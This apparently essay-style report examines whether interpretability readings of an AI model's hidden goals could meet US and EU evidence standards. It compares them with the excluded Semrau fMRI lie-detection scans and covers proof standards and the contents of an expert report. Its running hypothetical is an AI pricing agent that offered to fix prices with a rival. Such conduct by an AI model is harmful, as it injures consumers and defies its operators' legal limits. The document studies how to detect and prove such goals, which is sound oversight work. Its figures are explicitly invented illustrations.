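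Even if the rule never takes effect, its accompanying draft note suggests what a judge might ask about an NLA. Courts would consider whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether others could reproduce its output, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators had access to the system. Under the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find its reliability unproven. The side offering the result could overcome this with evidence of how developers trained the system and validation studies showing a low error rate. An NLA is a large neural network that nobody fully understands, so its admission would depend heavily on validation studies.

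US judges also have a reference manual on scientific evidence, and its 2025 edition added a chapter on AI, *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025). The chapter endorses no particular application. It suggests that judges ask whether an AI model's use in court matches the purpose of its design, whether the jury understands its limitations and risks, and whether it is authentic, relevant, reliable and material to the issue. The first question is awkward for NLAs, because researchers train them to make activations recoverable from text, not to establish motives. Baker and Hobart also point out that case law on AI is limited, and that even as it grows, courts will need to examine each system on the facts instead of relying on precedent alone.

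### Brain-scan lie detection

The closest precedent is the fraud prosecution of Lorne Semrau, a psychologist who ran two companies that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes. Prosecutors charged him with billing government health programmes for more expensive services than his psychiatrists had recorded. He said he had acted in good faith and offered a brain scan to support this.

The scan used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Steven Laken, whose company sold the test, scanned Semrau while asking him questions such as whether he had used a billing code to cheat Medicare. Laken concluded from the first session that Semrau was "not deceptive" about the codes, but from the second, which concerned a separate billing charge, that he was deceptive. Laken attributed the second result to fatigue and repeated that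 test two weeks later, and Semrau passed.

The trial court excluded the evidence, and a jury convicted Semrau on three counts. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit upheld the exclusion in *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (Stranch, 2012) under Rule 702 and also under Rule 403, which lets judges exclude relevant evidence if its risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value.

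Most of the court's reasons would apply to readings of a model's activations:

- **Laboratory tests.** Laken's research subjects had pretended to steal a ring or a watch, with little at stake. He reported accuracies of 86 to 97% in some studies and 71% in another, but no error rate existed for real accusations. Models with planted goals are the equivalent of these pretend thefts.
- **A different kind of subject.** Semrau was 63, and the people in the studies were 18 to 50. An expert who tested a probe on short chats, or on another version of the model, would have a similar problem with months of price negotiations.
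- **Repeated testing.** The court worried that Laken's approach could justify testing anyone until they passed. Investigators can repeat an analysis of a model thousands of times at little cost, so they have even more opportunity to do this.
- **A general answer to a specific question.** Laken could say only that Semrau was truthful overall, and conceded that he might have lied on important questions. Evidence that a model tends to deceive likewise doesn't show that it was deceptive in a particular message.
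- **One-sided testing.** The prosecution didn't know about the scans beforehand, so Semrau could have hidden a bad result. A developer that tests its own model in private has the same advantage.

The case also shows how an error rate can be misinterpreted. Laken discounted the result that Semrau was deceptive, saying such results were accurate only 6% of the time. The figure came from a study in which only 6% of truthful people passed. A statistician testified that this figure didn't justify the claim that someone who fails has a 6% chance of lying. To calculate that chance, Laken would also have needed to know how often liars fail and how common liars are among the people tested. *More on Semrau* (2012) called it encouraging that the court recognized the need for two parameters. An expert who gave only a probe's false-alarm rate could lead a jury to make the same mistake.

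A month before the appeal decision, a judge in a Maryland murder trial also refused to admit an fMRI lie-detection test. According to the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *fMRI and Lie Detection*, he relied on the *Frye* standard, which requires that scientists generally accept a method. Some states still use this standard, and an NLA's account of a motive would probably fail it too.

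### Where a model differs from a brain

Interpretability evidence differs from Laken's scans in several ways that help the investigator. Laken acknowledged that his scans could show only what Semrau believed while being scanned, years after the billing. Investigators who have the weights and the full transcript can recompute the activations from the moment when the pricing agent wrote its first offer.

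They can also copy the model and give both companies' experts the same copy, which answers the objection about one-sided testing. Each side can propose its own instructions and comparisons, and the model won't get tired or remember the previous test. More importantly, the experts can change the suspected cause and see whether the model's behavior changes. Laken could only correlate brain activity with lying, because he couldn't remove a supposed intention from Semrau's brain and check whether Semrau would still make the same billing decision.

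The court doubted whether anyone could test fMRI on real lies, because only Semrau knew whether he was lying. The pricing model's aim is hidden too, but investigators can test claims about it by re-running the model under new instructions, which partly answers the court's doubt.

The court also worried that lie detection would interfere with the jury's role in judging a witness's credibility. This matters less for a model that isn't testifying, because jurors have little experience of judging what a model means. But jurors may be too impressed by the technology. An NLA description such as "looking for a way to keep prices up" reads like a confession, so a judge might exclude it under Rule 403 but admit a probe score that jurors would be less likely to misread.

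### From many runs to one offer

Scientists usually study groups, while courts have to decide what happened in one case. David Faigman, John Monahan and Christopher Slobogin call reasoning from group to individual "G2i". In a 2014 article, they distinguish framework evidence, which describes a general scientific finding, from diagnostic evidence, which applies it to an individual. They argue that courts should use different standards for admitting each, since good general research doesn't guarantee that experts can diagnose individual cases.

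To attribute the price offer to a learned goal, the expert must take this step twice, first from the models that researchers have studied to the retailer's model, and then from re-runs of that model to the offer it actually sent. The first inference is weaker, because the retailer's model may differ in important ways from small models or models with planted goals. The second is stronger than the equivalent inference about a person, because the re-runs use copies of the same model in the same situation.

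A simple calculation shows how the second inference can work. In the ablation example, at most 9 of the 62 offers would have happened without the ablated direction. The probability that an offer depended on it is therefore at least

$$\frac{62-9}{62} \approx 0.85$$

This treats the recorded offer as typical of the re-runs and ignores sampling error. US courts sometimes reason similarly about toxic exposures. If a sound study shows that exposure more than doubles the risk of a disease, and an exposed patient resembles the study's subjects, then the exposure more likely than not caused that patient's illness.

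The same calculation, applied to the earlier comparison of models and instructions, gives at least 97% for the retailer's instruction (58 of 60 offers) and 92% for the choice of model (55 of 60). A court could therefore find that each was probably a cause.

### Standards of proof

Most civil claims must be proved on the balance of probabilities, which Americans call a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely than not to be true. Some issues require "clear and convincing" evidence, which means roughly that the claim is highly probable. In California, a plaintiff who wants punitive damages must prove malice, oppression or fraud to this standard. Criminal guilt requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and courts generally avoid translating this into a percentage.

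The table estimates which parts of a goal attribution could meet each standard today. It assumes that investigators have the exact model, complete transcripts and the developer's cooperation, which few investigations have had.

| Claim | Balance of probabilities | Clear and convincing | Beyond reasonable doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation: the agent represented a high margin | Yes | Possibly, if different methods agree and the other side's expert reproduces the result | Unlikely |
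| Use: this helped select the offer | Yes, if the ablation passes its comparisons and a replay of the original transcript agrees | Possibly, if the effect is large | Unlikely |
| Persistence: it would do so under other instructions and scores | Yes, if re-runs show it | Yes for the conduct, possibly for the representation behind it | Possibly for the conduct alone |
| Origin: the disposition came from training | Yes, if an earlier version behaves differently | Possibly, but not for particular training examples | Unlikely |

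Persistence does best because investigators can measure conduct directly and reduce sampling error with more runs. Representation does well only because the claim is modest and doesn't require the agent to have been pursuing a high margin.

A full attribution needs all four claims to be true. If each has an 80% probability given that the earlier ones hold, the probability that all four are true is $0.8^4$, or about 41%. For that combined probability to exceed 50%, each claim would need a probability of about 84%. Courts don't usually multiply probabilities, and juries typically consider each element of a claim separately. But an expert who says that the model "probably had a learned goal" because each of the four claims is probable is making an arithmetic mistake. With today's methods, the full attribution would probably fall short of the civil standard in most real cases, even where a narrower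 finding could meet it.

In a criminal trial, the defence has an easier task than the prosecution because it only needs to raise a reasonable doubt. A retailer accused of deliberately using its AI agents to fix prices might offer evidence of a learned goal to cast doubt on whether any manager intended the price-fixing. The retailer wouldn't have to prove that the model had the goal, but its evidence would still have to satisfy Rule 702. The court didn't relax that rule for Semrau, who was also a defendant trying to disprove intent.

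Prosecutors face another obstacle if an outside expert relies on probe readings that the developer's staff produced. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court limited an expert's use of an absent analyst's statements because a defendant has the right to confront witnesses. Furman reports that most lower courts seem to read the decision as barring an expert from even relying on an absent analyst's report if the analyst made it for use as testimony. The prosecution might therefore have to call the people who ran the probe. *Who Cross-Examines the Algorithm?* (Harris, 2026) treats it as an open question whether a human expert can solve the confrontation problem when the opinion comes from a machine.

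### Evidence before an agency

Agencies can often use evidence more freely than courts can. When the FTC tries a case before its own administrative law judge, its rules allow relevant, material and reliable evidence, including some hearsay, and Rule 702 doesn't apply. If the FTC sues in federal court, the ordinary rules of evidence apply.

The FTC must still prove its case on the balance of probabilities, but its factual findings are hard to overturn on appeal. The court accepts a finding if substantial evidence supports it, even if the court would have preferred another explanation. Substantial evidence means enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion. If the FTC found that a model's disposition made further price-fixing likely, and re-runs by a competent expert supported this, a court might uphold the finding even if the developer's expert had a plausible alternative.

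Secrecy doesn't automatically rule out expert evidence in these cases. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), a dispute over disability benefits, an expert refused to hand over the private data behind her testimony. The Supreme Court rejected a rule that such testimony can never be substantial evidence, but accepted that the refusal might count against her. An agency could therefore rely on confidential readings from a developer, but a reviewing court might discount them if the other side couldn't check them.

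The European Commission has no equivalent of Rule 702. EU courts assess evidence freely, mainly by its reliability. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice held that courts reviewing the Commission's complex assessments must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and whether it can support the conclusions. The Court also has full power to cancel, reduce or increase fines under the AI Act. A reading might therefore justify the "serious and substantiated concern" that lets the Commission ask for a risk to be reduced, but be too weak to support a fine.

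### What an expert report should contain

In federal civil cases, an expert hired to testify normally has to disclose every opinion, the reasons for it, the data considered and the fee. Ontario may soon ask for more. Its Civil Rules Committee has proposed rules that would require disclosure of AI systems, training methods and prompts, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026). A report on a model's goals should include at least:

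1. The exact opinion, with separate conclusions on representation, use, persistence and origin.
2. The model version, settings and transcripts, any missing records, and who ran each tool.
3. The analysis plan, its date, and a log of every later change and every test, including unfavourable ones. Without this log, the other side can raise the objection to Semrau's third scan.
4. The results, with their uncertainty and the controls described earlier.
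5. Hit and false-alarm rates, the models they came from, and how those models differ from the one in dispute.
6. Every AI tool used in the analysis, with its version and prompts.
7. The explanations that remain possible, including those that blame the expert's own client.
8. The code and directions needed to repeat the tests, and a secure way for the other side to run its own.
9. The expert's financial ties to either company.

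The central opinion for the pricing case might read as follows, with invented numbers:

> "Just before the first offer to a rival, the model's activations represented a high margin more strongly than in 98% of routine pricing decisions. Removing this representation cut offers from 62 to 9 in 100 re-runs. Removing unrelated representations by the same amount left between 55 and 66. The model made 2 offers under a neutral instruction, and a comparison model made 5 under the original instruction, so both the instruction and the choice of model contributed. These tests do not show that the model pursues profit when nobody has asked it to."

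The retailer's lawyers might want something stronger, and the developer's lawyers would probably emphasize the last sentence. If their experts can't agree even on the measurements, Rule 706 allows the judge to appoint a neutral expert, who could run both sides' tests on the same copy of the model.
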